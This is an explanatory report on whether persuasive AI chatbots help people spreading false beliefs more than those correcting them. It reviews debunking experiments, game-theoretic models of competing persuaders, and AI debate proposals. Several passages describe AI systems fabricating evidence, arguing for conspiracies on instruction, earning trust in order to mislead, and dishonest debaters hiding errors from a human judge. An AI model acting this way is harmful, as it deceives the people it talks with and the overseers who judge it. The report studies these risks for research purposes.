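# Whether persuasive AI dialogue favors manipulators or correctors when both can use it

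## The question and how it is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe by talking with them. In a growing number of experiments, an AI argues with one person at a time and responds to that person's own reasons. A few minutes of this often changes how sure the person is of a claim. The same model can argue for or against the claim, as its operator chooses. The question is whether this helps people who want to mislead the public more than people who want to correct false beliefs, when both can use the models cheaply.

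In this report, a manipulator is anyone who uses AI dialogue to move people toward a false belief, and a corrector is anyone who uses it to move people toward an accurate one. The labels depend on whether the belief is accurate, not on motive or method. Someone who sincerely thinks NASA faked the moon landing and sets up a chatbot to spread the idea is therefore a manipulator, and a health agency that uses a chatbot to promote a safe vaccine by playing on people's emotions is a corrector. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, instead defines manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

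The question is about what scholars of war call the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They have studied it for machine guns and cyber-weapons, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extended it to published research, which can help both attackers and defenders. For beliefs, offense means talking people into something false, and defense means keeping them from believing it or talking them out of it afterward.

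The comparison with security is limited because false beliefs are harder to correct than software. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to every machine automatically, which Shevlane and Dafoe give as one reason publishing software flaws tends to help defenders. A correction to a false belief has to reach people individually, and they have to be willing to listen. Even in security, researchers have not agreed on a single measure of the balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats it as the investment each side needs to win, while *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can also refer to the extent of the damage or the difficulty of the task. With beliefs, too, the result could depend on the measure, since one side could change each person's beliefs more while the other changes more people's beliefs.

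Four answers are possible. AI dialogue might favor correctors, if true claims come with more and better evidence, or manipulators, if they can use whichever argument works best, true or not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, set out both possibilities before testing them. The two sides might also cancel out, which Jones and Bergen mention as one reason AI persuasion may change little overall. Finally, there may be no general answer, because the result depends on who controls the models and the audience. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect AI to shift persuasive power toward those with expertise, money, personal data and the fewest regulatory barriers, and none of these advantages depends on being honest.

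### Three quantities

Choosing among the four answers requires three quantities that are easy to confuse. The effect per conversation is how far one conversation with one AI moves a person. The effect of hearing both sides is how far a person has moved after talking with both a manipulator's AI and a corrector's AI, in either order. Reach is the share of a population that talks with a given side's AI.

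Some simple accounting connects them. Let $m$ be the share of people who talk only with the manipulator's AI, $c$ the share who talk only with the corrector's, and $b$ the share who talk with both. Let $E_m$, $E_c$ and $E_b$ be the average change in belief in the false claim within each group. If people who talk with neither AI stay where they are, the average change across the population is

$$m E_m + c E_c + b E_b$$

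where $E_c$ is negative if the corrector is any good. Most experiments measure $E_m$ or $E_c$. They leave $m$, $c$ and $b$ open, and $E_b$ does not follow from the other two effects.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people is undecided about a false rumor, with everyone at 50 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each side's AI moves whoever talks with it by 12 points, in opposite directions, so an experiment on single conversations would find a draw. But the manipulator has put its AI inside a popular app and talks with 1,000 people, while the corrector buys advertisements and gets 100. If nobody hears both, average belief in the rumor rises by about 1.1 points, and the corrector has undone only a tenth of the manipulator's work. Now suppose instead that the corrector's 100 people had all talked with the manipulator's AI first. Subtraction would put them back at 50. They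 might also stay close to 62 because the first story stuck, or drop below 50 because they resent the deception, and the 12-point figure is compatible with all of these. (In the experiments of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who learned that the AI had misled them, and then talked with a correcting AI, ended up below where they had started.)

A reach of 100 people in 10,000 is roughly what one real attempt to get people to talk with an AI achieved. Yale researchers showed 8,000 people an advertisement that offered a dollar for discussing politics with an AI, and 73 of them held a conversation of at least two turns, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. This is a second-hand account of a single advertisement, and it does not cover people who already bring their questions to a chatbot every day.

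### How a persuasion experiment works

Much of the evidence on single conversations comes from one design. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used it with people who believed a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated it with variations, and its second experiment shows the steps clearly.

Participants, all adults in the United States, describe a conspiracy theory they find credible and explain what convinced them. A language model condenses this into a one-sentence statement, and participants rate their confidence in it on a slider from 0 to 100. Only those at 50 or above stay in the analysis. The researchers then randomly assign participants to groups. One group talks with an AI that argues against the theory, another gets a single tailored message instead of a conversation, and the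 control group talks with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Afterward everyone rates the same statement again.

Studies assign people to groups at random because those who would choose to argue with a chatbot probably differ from those who would not. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, so any later difference between the groups, beyond chance variation, must come from the conversation.

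The control group accounts for regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one moment to the next, so a study that keeps only people who rated a theory at 50 or above will include some whose first rating was unusually high for them. Their second rating will tend to be lower even if nothing persuaded them. In this experiment, average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among people who argued with the AI, and by 1.4 points in the control group. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two falls, about 13 points.

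That figure is only as good as the ratings behind it, and Costello and colleagues checked two ways in which it might mislead:

- People can quit halfway. About 5% of those arguing with the AI dropped out, against about 2% in the control group, and if the AI had annoyed the quitters, leaving them out would flatter the result. When the researchers counted every dropout as someone who had not moved at all, the effect was still 12.5 points.
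- The one-sentence statement often contained the participant's own evidence. Someone could then lower their rating because one detail turned out to be wrong while still believing the theory. In a separate experiment the researchers left such details out of the statement, and belief fell by about as much as before.

Believers in a conspiracy theory differ from skeptics in many ways, so an experiment that talked believers out of a theory and skeptics into it could not separate the effect of the argument's direction from the effect of who heard it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore recruited people who were unsure about a theory, with ratings between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to an AI arguing for it or an AI arguing against it. In most of their experiments, the two sets of instructions were identical except for which side the AI should argue. They had no control group because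 control participants in earlier studies had barely changed their views. That seems fine for comparing the two directions, but a bit weaker for estimating the absolute size of either effect, since the earlier control groups consisted of believers.

To find out whether a change lasts, researchers contact participants again later. In their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues did so after 10 days and two months, and found no significant drift back toward the old belief. Other effects fade. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which used chatbots to challenge people's assumptions about political parties, found no persistent effect on its main outcomes.

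The exact numbers in the 2024 study need some care because *Science* published an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected dataset, which has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. With the corrected data, belief still fell by roughly 20%, and the effect still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

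Papers usually report an effect in points and as a standardized effect size, most often Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread. In the *Just the Facts* experiment, the difference was about 13 points and ratings before the conversation had a standard deviation of about 15, which gives a d of 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

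d depends on who is in the study and on which spread the researchers divide by. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied undecided people, whose ratings were packed closely together between 25 and 75, so a fall of 12.1 points gave an effect of 1.06 (on Hedges' g, a near-identical measure). In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, a fall of 10.9 points gave a d of only 0.54. Costello and colleagues divided by the average of the spreads before and after the conversation; dividing by the earlier spread alone would have given 0.70. Points are the safer unit for comparing studies, though a 12-point shift among undecided people is not quite the same as one among committed believers.

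Averages also don't show how the change was spread across people. A mean fall of 14.6 points could come from everyone shifting slightly or from a few people giving up the theory, so the share of believers who crossed to the "false" half of the scale is also useful. It was 23% among those who argued with the AI and 1.5% in the control group.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the d of 0.88 runs from 0.69 to 1.07, which leaves little doubt that the conversation worked. Comparing two persuaders is harder than showing that one works. When Costello and colleagues compared different versions of their debunking AI, they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 to 7 points and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.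 A study of that size could easily miss a 3-point advantage for the manipulator, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that the two sides are equal.

None of these designs measures how many people these conversations would reach outside a study. Everyone in the treatment group talks with the AI because they signed up to, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations* acknowledges that entrenched partisans may be unlikely to seek out such a conversation on their own.

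### Why conspiracy theories and vaccines

Conspiracy theories became the usual test case because belief in them seemed the hardest to change. Many psychologists had argued that people hold such beliefs to satisfy needs, such as control, certainty or a sense of being unique, and that facts would therefore not change their minds. Costello and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was little evidence that anything could persuade people who already believed. If a conversation can shift these beliefs, it can plausibly shift others. Researchers can also find participants easily, since by some estimates as many as half of Americans believe a conspiracy theory.

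Researchers probably choose vaccines as a subject for more practical reasons. The evidence on the main questions is strong, which makes it fairly clear which side is the corrector, and false beliefs about vaccines can lead to deaths. Studies can also measure whether people get vaccinated, as well as their ratings on a slider. Many political disputes lack these advantages. If an AI persuades someone to support a carbon tax, for example, it is hard to call their new position accurate or inaccurate.

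But a conspiracy theory can be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues define one, roughly, as a claim that two or more actors secretly coordinated to bring something about, in a matter of public interest that is not public knowledge. Watergate fitted that description until reporters and investigators uncovered it. When the researchers had an AI system with web access check the theories their participants named, it rated 91% as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between. One recurring topic was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is much more credible than the idea that the Earth is flat. So in a small share of these conversations, the AI arguing against the theory may have misled the participant.

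## Theories of competition between persuaders

Theories of competition between persuaders predate chatbots. Economists have modelled lawyers and lobbyists arguing before a decision-maker, and AI researchers have asked whether a person could judge an argument between two machines with more knowledge than the person has. The theories disagree mostly about whether the listener can check a persuader's claims and whether the same listener hears both sides.

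### Reason as an asymmetric weapon

In the 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known case that truth has an advantage in logical argument. He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for everyone, and asymmetric if it is stronger in the hands of the good side. Violence and moving documentaries are both symmetric. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. When both sides use symmetric weapons, the side that is right wins about half the time, depending in this example on who hired the better film-maker. Alexander thinks logical argument is asymmetric because people who are right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts.

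Alexander was answering the journalist Tim Harford, who had argued that a bold lie is memorable, that the facts against it are fiddly, and that correcting people can make them cling to the lie. The evidence is now mostly against the last claim. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported such a "backfire effect", but two other researchers failed to reproduce it, and a bigger study by all four found that fact-checking generally did not backfire. This doesn't refute Harford's point about memorable lies, and Alexander's only answer to that point is that facts work slowly.

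Alexander limits his claim to ideal conditions, which he says may never occur in real life. At a minimum, two people have to talk by choice and with mutual respect, stick to one subject, and have no audience to score points in front of. Each should also accept that they might be the one who is wrong. He thinks this kind of debate hardly ever happens and cannot scale.

AI dialogue changes how far debate can scale. A chatbot can hold millions of private, patient, two-way conversations on a single subject, which meets most of Alexander's conditions for good debate. But a model instructed to argue that NASA faked the moon landing is not open to being wrong, and the person talking with it may not be able to tell. A manipulator can therefore copy the form of a good debate without the openness that makes it favor truth.

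Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, gives a psychological reason to expect truth to do well. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look for reasons to trust the speaker, and judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. On one famous logic puzzle, only about one person in ten finds the answer alone, but most small groups find it, because whoever has the right answer can explain it and the others can see that the explanation works. If persuasion usually works this way, a chatbot persuades people mainly by giving them good reasons, and there are fewer good reasons to believe false conclusions than true ones.

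People can check an answer to the puzzle using only the information it provides, but someone who hears that a study of 40,000 children found a link between a vaccine and seizures has no comparable way to check the claim. They can compare it with their existing beliefs, but this leads them to reject surprising truths as well as lies. Mercier worries more about people rejecting good information than about them accepting bad information, which gives correctors little reason for optimism.

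In a later post, carried by Play Podcasts, Alexander suggested that the asymmetry might be reversed on some issues, so that rational debate leads people away from the right answer. He took the idea from Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which discusses bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples prepare it over several days. Because the poison can take years to do visible harm, a clever skeptic could easily have talked them out of the tedious steps. Vaccines are hard to defend for a similar reason, since people see the side effects but not the illnesses that vaccines prevent.

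### Whether lies are easier to tell than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every step of an argument while the opponent only has to show that one step is wrong. Suppose a false conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent points to the half that contains the error, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the judge has a single step to check, and can pick the right winner without being able to follow the whole argument.

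This argument requires an opponent, and someone talking alone with a manipulator's AI doesn't have one. It therefore supports optimism about people who hear both sides at once, but has little bearing on the one-sided conversations in most persuasion experiments. Researchers have since tested the two-sided case with AI debaters.

The opponent also has to know where the error is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument whose steps all look fine, and neither side can locate the mistake. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but can't show the judge why. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, each random check has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't just reject all such arguments, because long arguments for true conclusions look the same. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen,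 Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids the problem under certain assumptions, one of which is roughly that the honest side's argument does not depend on tiny differences in probability.

Obfuscation is probably a minor problem for most of the beliefs researchers have studied. For example, people found the errors in the arguments that the moon landing was faked decades ago, and a model can point them out. Obfuscation matters more for new and technical claims, such as a statistical reanalysis of last month's vaccine data, where nobody has found the error yet.

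A more common complaint is that refuting nonsense takes more effort than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, joked in 2013 that it takes an order of magnitude more energy, and people now call this Brandolini's law. Anyone can make up a statistic in seconds, but someone refuting it may have to track down the supposed source, read it and explain what it actually found.

Language models make it cheap both to write a lie and to refute one. If a lie used to take one minute to write and its refutation ten, and a model now writes either for a fraction of a cent, the refutation may still cost ten times as much, but the corrector can afford it. Models can't reduce the time it takes to read the refutation in the same way. If a manipulator makes five false claims in one message, the corrector must either answer all five at length or answer two and appear to concede the rest.

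One advantage of dialogue for correctors is that a chatbot can find out which argument convinced someone of a false claim and concentrate on that one, as in the debunking experiments of Costello and colleagues. A fact-checking article has to cover every popular argument for the claim, because its author doesn't know which one convinced the reader.

### Invented evidence and captured trust

The simplest argument that manipulators have the advantage is that lying gives them more options. A persuader who is free to lie can still tell the truth, so for any given conclusion, permission to lie cannot make a persuader who chooses well less convincing, at least until somebody checks. If the best real study is weak, the manipulator can invent a stronger one, including details such as the sample size and the name of the hospital.

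That argument is correct, but it compares two persuaders defending the same conclusion. A manipulator and a corrector defend opposite conclusions, and the corrector's usually has more real evidence behind it. The outcome depends on whether the best invented case for the false claim is more persuasive than the best honest case for the true one, which logic alone can't determine. Invented evidence also has to seem plausible to the listener, which is harder if they know something about the subject or look it up afterward.

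Barnes made a broader case for concern in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in the time of GPT-3, years before the experiments described here. She worries that AI can produce fake photographs and videos on demand, which might sway people even when they know the material could be fake. She also worries that an AI assistant could be accurate about everyday matters its user can check, and that the user would then believe it about matters they can't check. Even a temporary effect is enough if people come to prefer the persuader over other sources and return to it before the effect wears off.

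Barnes also points out that developers could easily train for persuasion. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for about 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with the person reporting what they now think. Developers could tell from these reports whether a conversation had persuaded someone, but not whether the resulting belief was true.

Barnes gives the best reply to her own argument. People who were easy for strangers to manipulate would presumably have done badly throughout human evolution, so there shouldn't be many simple tricks left that work on us. Past attempts at persuasion mostly fit this. Barnes found that studies of propaganda reported small effects, perhaps one or two percentage points of vote share, and that political canvassing seemed to do little. She put only a 15% chance on AI becoming so persuasive, well before it could plan strategically over long periods,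 that about half of people would come to trust it over their other sources even after being warned that it might be lying.

Later experiments don't fit easily with the evolutionary argument, because a few minutes with an unfamiliar AI were enough to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Mercier's account may reconcile the two. Ancestors who ignored good arguments would have done badly, as would those who fell for tricks, so we should expect people to resist tricks but still respond to reasons. If that's right, manipulators need to produce arguments that look like good reasons, which language models do well.

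### When persuaders can withhold but not lie

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; published in the *Rand Journal of Economics* in 1986) shows when competition between persuaders protects a listener. In its model, persuaders know the relevant facts and care only about the listener's decision. They can show or hide evidence but cannot fake it.

Even without competition, a single persuader can be pushed to disclose the truth. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a used car, from 1 to 10, and can either prove it with an inspection report or keep quiet. A shrewd buyer reasons that the owner of a 10 would show the report, so silence means 9 or less. The owner of a 9 then does better by showing the report too, because silence would lump the car in with worse ones. The same reasoning applies at each step down the scale, so every seller with a car better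 than a 1 discloses. This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a report and what the seller wants. A naive buyer, who infers nothing from silence, overpays for a bad car.

When two persuaders want opposite things, even a naive listener can reach the right conclusion. This listener believes whatever someone proves and never wonders what has been left out. In a hypothetical vaccine trial with 10,000 people in each group, 12 vaccinated and 11 unvaccinated people developed heart inflammation.

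1. The manipulator proves that 12 vaccinated people developed heart inflammation and leaves out the other group. The listener decides against the vaccine.
2. With all the evidence, the listener would have decided in favor. Because the two persuaders have opposite interests, the corrector prefers that decision.
3. The corrector knows about the 11 unvaccinated cases and can prove them, so it does. The listener switches.
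4. The manipulator would like to reverse this, but can only add further true facts, and the full set of true facts supports the vaccine.

When persuaders have opposing interests, a wrong decision never lasts, because one of them always wants to overturn it and has the proof. If both gained from the same mistake, as two makers of similar drugs might, both would keep quiet. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener.

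Step 3 fails once persuaders can lie and the listener cannot check. Suppose the manipulator replies that there were only 2 cases among the unvaccinated, and that the health agency inflated the figure to 11. The corrector still has the true figure and wants to show it, but the listener now hears two confident claims and cannot tell which is true. A listener who is shrewd about what a persuader's silence implies gains nothing here, because both persuaders have given a figure.

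Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and contain no proof. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows that in a cheap-talk model, a listener cannot fully learn the truth, however many senders there are. So launching more correcting chatbots would not by itself let a listener fully learn the truth.

Real conversations with AI fall between proof and cheap talk. A model can give a link, and the user can open it, though many won't. How much of the protection remains depends on how easy it is to check claims and how many people do.

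Lies can also be possible but expensive. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models legal proceedings in which the cost of producing evidence depends on what the person really did. For instance, a factory that dumped its waste could forge a year of disposal records, but forging them would cost more than an honest factory spends keeping real ones. A court can therefore learn something from the records even if they could have been forged. Language models remove much of this difference for written claims, since a false sentence costs as much to generate as a true one. The remaining deterrent is the consequences of being found out, most of which an anonymous manipulator can avoid.

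### How a second persuader can make things worse

Even when nobody can lie, adding an opponent does not always help the listener. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies persuaders who may or may not have evidence, so the listener can't tell someone who is hiding evidence from someone who has none. Unlike in the vaccine example, the two persuaders don't have copies of the same evidence. If disclosing and hiding are both free, a second persuader has no effect on what the first one reveals. If one of these actions is costly, a second persuader leads the first to reveal more or less, depending on which action it is.

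Suppose that a persuader wants a listener's belief to be high, but that presenting evidence is worth the effort only if it raises the belief by at least 5 points. The persuader has evidence that would put the belief at 48. If the persuader stayed silent, the belief would be 43, because the listener would suspect that the persuader was hiding something. Presenting the evidence therefore gains 5 points, which is just enough to justify the effort.

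Now a second persuader joins in. The first one privately thinks 48 is the right number, and so expects any further evidence to pull a listener who is at 43 upward on average, say to 45. Disclosing now gains only 3 points, and the first persuader stays silent. This happens even if the second persuader is an opponent, because the effect comes from the information in the opponent's evidence and not from the opponent's aims. (The numbers are only an illustration, and in the full model the listener also adjusts to the new silence.)

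When a second persuader joins, the listener gains what that persuader reveals but loses some of what the first would have revealed alone. Kartik and colleagues show that the loss can exceed the gain. They also find that making disclosure easier can harm a listener who has several persuaders, although it helps a listener who has only one. AI makes evidence easier to find and present, but that doesn't necessarily leave listeners better informed.

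The results are more encouraging when hiding evidence costs more than revealing it. Each persuader then reveals more because the other is present, and the listener always benefits from having a second one. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator gave Honda for failing to report death and injury claims. An earlier paper, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), found the same pattern under some conditions when falsifying information is costly. If this carries over to chatbots, penalties for deception and the presence of a corrector would reinforce each other.

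In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) drop the assumption that persuaders start out knowing more than the listener. Their persuaders choose what information to produce, much as a company chooses which tests to run on a product. Competition can increase or reduce how much persuaders reveal, and they identify the condition that determines whether it can reduce it. Roughly, each persuader must be able to bring about any possible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. When that holds, competing persuaders never reveal less than colluding ones would. In an earlier version, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) also found that, under a suitable condition, persuaders with completely opposed interests reveal everything.

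A corrector can easily fail to meet this condition. For example, the data that would settle a dispute may be in hospital records that only the other side can access. "Never less" also allows for competition that brings out different information instead of more, and the listener may have needed the information that was left out.

Some laboratory evidence supports the optimistic case. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a game with one persuader to a game with two competing persuaders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two together revealed more than the single persuader did. But in these models a persuader chooses how informative a test will be and cannot misreport its result or take back what someone else has revealed. A manipulator's chatbot can come close to doing both by telling people that the official figures are fake.

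### Designing AI to favor true claims

Lukas Finnveden treats the balance between true and false persuasion as something developers and institutions can change. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for AI's ability to persuade people of true things, compared with its ability to persuade them of anything. He wants the first to be high relative to the second, but he doesn't expect this to happen automatically. As with Barnes's 30 million chats, the problem is that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

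Some of his proposals would restore the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts rely on. If an AI breaks its argument into small parts that people can spot-check, listeners can reasonably distrust any other AI that doesn't. Researchers could also run experiments to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead people toward the truth. Independent evaluators could test whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking with a given AI about related matters. If people do systematically worse, the AI is probably misleading them, even if each of its statements is accurate.

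Finnveden also suggests that the law might forbid AI systems from telling different audiences directly contradictory things. He is more wary of laws against blatant falsehoods, which could be good if courts applied them sensibly but could also be used to push a political agenda.

These measures can restrain the big AI companies' products, but a manipulator can avoid them by running their own copy of an open model. The measures would still help if most people learned to ignore AI systems that nobody had evaluated. However, people would need to tell trustworthy evaluators from fake ones, and Finnveden acknowledges that those who are bad at judging sources will also be bad at finding better ways to judge them.

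He is more hopeful about getting people to adopt such tools early. People who sincerely hold a belief should expect a truth-seeking AI to confirm it, so they have reason to support one before they know what it will conclude. Alexander makes the same point with a story about a psychiatrist whose deluded patient thinks he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. They agree to both take the medication, since each expects it to cure the other. This argument could persuade the sincere believer who sets up a moon-landing chatbot, but not a government that knows its story is false.

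### Cancelling for a single listener

People often assume that if both sides have equally good AI, their effects will cancel. For one listener who hears both, probability theory shows what this would involve. A Bayesian, meaning someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, multiplies their odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

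Evidence worth 3 to 1 for a claim is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. After hearing this evidence, their odds are 3 to 1, which is 75%. If they then hear separate evidence worth 3 to 1 against the claim, they return to 1 to 1, or 50%, and they would also end at 50% if they heard the two pieces of evidence in the opposite order.

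Even for this ideal listener, two messages that cancel each other can produce changes of different sizes in percentage points when each is heard alone. Suppose the listener starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The manipulator alone would move them to 12 to 1, or about 92%, a rise of 12 points. The corrector alone would move them to 4 to 3, or about 57%, a fall of 23 points. Adding the two changes predicts that a listener who hears both will end up at 69%, but they return to 80%. An experimenter who measured each side separately and subtracted would therefore conclude that the corrector wins, even though the evidence on the two sides is equally strong.

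Unlike counter-evidence, a rebuttal removes support for a claim without adding evidence against it. Suppose the manipulator's 3 to 1 evidence was a leaked memo, and the corrector shows that the memo is a forgery. The listener's belief in the claim falls from 75% back to 50%. If the corrector also has separate evidence worth 3 to 1 against the claim, it falls to 25%. It might fall further if the listener decides that a true claim wouldn't have needed a forged memo. The rebuttal has no effect on someone who never saw the memo, but the separate evidence would still move that person from 50% to 25%.

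The number of claims also matters, so Brandolini's law applies here again. Five independent pieces of evidence, each worth 3 to 1, give odds of 243 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. If the corrector has time to discredit only one, the odds are still 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Discrediting four of the five leaves the listener at 75%. Rebutting the evidence one piece at a time therefore does very little to lower the listener's confidence until almost all the false evidence is gone.

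A sensible listener would not treat the five claims as independent, though. If all of them came from the same chatbot and one was a fabrication, the other four deserve much less trust. Exposing a source is therefore much more efficient than refuting its claims one by one. When the listener can't check, this tactic is also a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, because a manipulator can just as easily tell people that the health agency takes bribes.

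A small truth advantage, meaning that the same persuader does slightly better when arguing for what is true, could become large over many exchanges. If each exchange includes one piece of evidence for the truth worth 3.3 to 1 and one against it worth 3 to 1, a single exchange raises a listener's confidence in the truth from 50% to only 52%. After ten exchanges with fresh evidence each time, the odds are 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6 to 1, and the listener's confidence is 72%. Alexander hopes for something like this when he describes truth as a weak signal that gradually builds up. This buildup requires people to keep listening to both sides, and both sides to keep finding new things to say.

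### Cancelling across separate audiences

If the two sides talk to different people, nothing cancels inside anyone's head. Only the average can. The earlier formula for the average change in belief then has only two terms left:

$$m\,e_m - c\,e_c$$

Here $m$ and $c$ are again the two sides' reaches, and $e_m$ and $e_c$ are the absolute sizes of their effects in points. The average change is zero when $m/c = e_c/e_m$. A corrector who moves people by 15 points can offset a manipulator who moves them by 10 but reaches one and a half times as many people.

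Better arguments can overcome only a limited disadvantage in reach. Someone at 50 cannot fall by more than 50 points, so against a manipulator who raises people's belief by 12 points, even a perfect corrector can offset a reach advantage of at most about 4 to 1. In the town from the earlier example, the manipulator reached ten times as many people, so no correction could have brought the average back to 50.

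An average change of zero can also hide harm. Suppose everyone rates their belief in a false claim at 50 out of 100. The manipulator moves half of them up to 62, and the corrector moves the other half down to 38. The mean is still 50, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

One standard way to score accuracy is the squared error, the square of the distance between a belief and the truth. Forecasting researchers use it because it gives forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they really think. With beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the truth at 0 because the claim is false, everyone starts with a squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Afterward the mean is

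$$\frac{0.62^2 + 0.38^2}{2} = \frac{0.3844 + 0.1444}{2} = 0.2644$$

Squared error rose by 0.134 for each person the manipulator reached and fell by only 0.106 for each person the corrector reached. Squaring penalizes confident errors more heavily, so any spread around an unchanged mean belief raises the average error. If everyone had heard both sides and returned to 50, the average would have stayed at 0.25.

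This result depends on the choice of score. The average absolute distance from the truth is 0.5 both before and after the split, so by that measure nothing changed. People's actions are probably a better guide. If the false claim is that a vaccine is dangerous, and parents refuse it once their belief passes 0.6, nobody refused before the split and half do after it. If they refuse above 0.45, everyone refused before and only half do after, so the same split is a big improvement. Separate audiences are most dangerous when the public starts out undecided but still acts sensibly.

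Barnes suggests that audiences may separate. If people come to fear manipulation by the other side's AI, they will try to ensure that they and their children only encounter material that fits what they already believe. At the extreme, she imagines groups so isolated that they can hardly cooperate. A correcting AI could then perform very well in every experiment but almost never talk with anyone who had heard the lies it could correct.

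## Experiments in which AI corrects false beliefs

Correcting AIs have performed well in experiments. Costello and colleagues began this line of research in 2024 with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Researchers have since changed the model, topic, instructions and comparison group, and the conversations have usually moved people toward the accurate belief, at least for a while. These experiments estimate $E_c$, the corrector's effect per conversation in the earlier formula. They don't show how a manipulator would have done with the same people, because the AI always argued for the accurate side.

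### The original debunking study

The 2024 study consisted of two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model each participant's reasons and initial rating, and told it to be as persuasive as possible. Participants knew they were talking with an AI. Each conversation had three rounds, and the average length was 8.4 minutes. The model's replies were often hundreds of words long.

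Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who argued with the AI lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. (The detailed figures here come from the 2024 version of the study, before the researchers corrected the data.)

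Differences in who answered the follow-up surveys don't seem to explain why the effect lasted two months. Even if the 14% who did not respond had all returned to their original belief, the effect in the first experiment would still have been 12.7 points.

The effect was smaller (about 6 points, with an interval from just above zero to 11) among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The effect on belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election was closer to the average, at about 11 points.

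The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, and average belief in the undiscussed ones fell by about 3 points. After two months, it was still 2.5 points below its starting level. This is useful to correctors, who can't hold a separate conversation about every false belief a person has.

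To check the AI's accuracy, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to review all 128 claims in a set of representative conversations, one for each major type of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true and one as misleading.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The conversations may have worked because people responded to the evidence, deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, warmed to a polite partner, or gave in to the amount of text. The reason matters because manipulators can easily copy politeness, apparent neutrality and length. If the evidence changed people's minds, correctors could have an advantage, since there is usually more real evidence for true claims than for false ones.

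Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers, compared the original kind of conversation with seven variations. Five changed what the AI did or how the researchers presented it, and two changed how they measured belief.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
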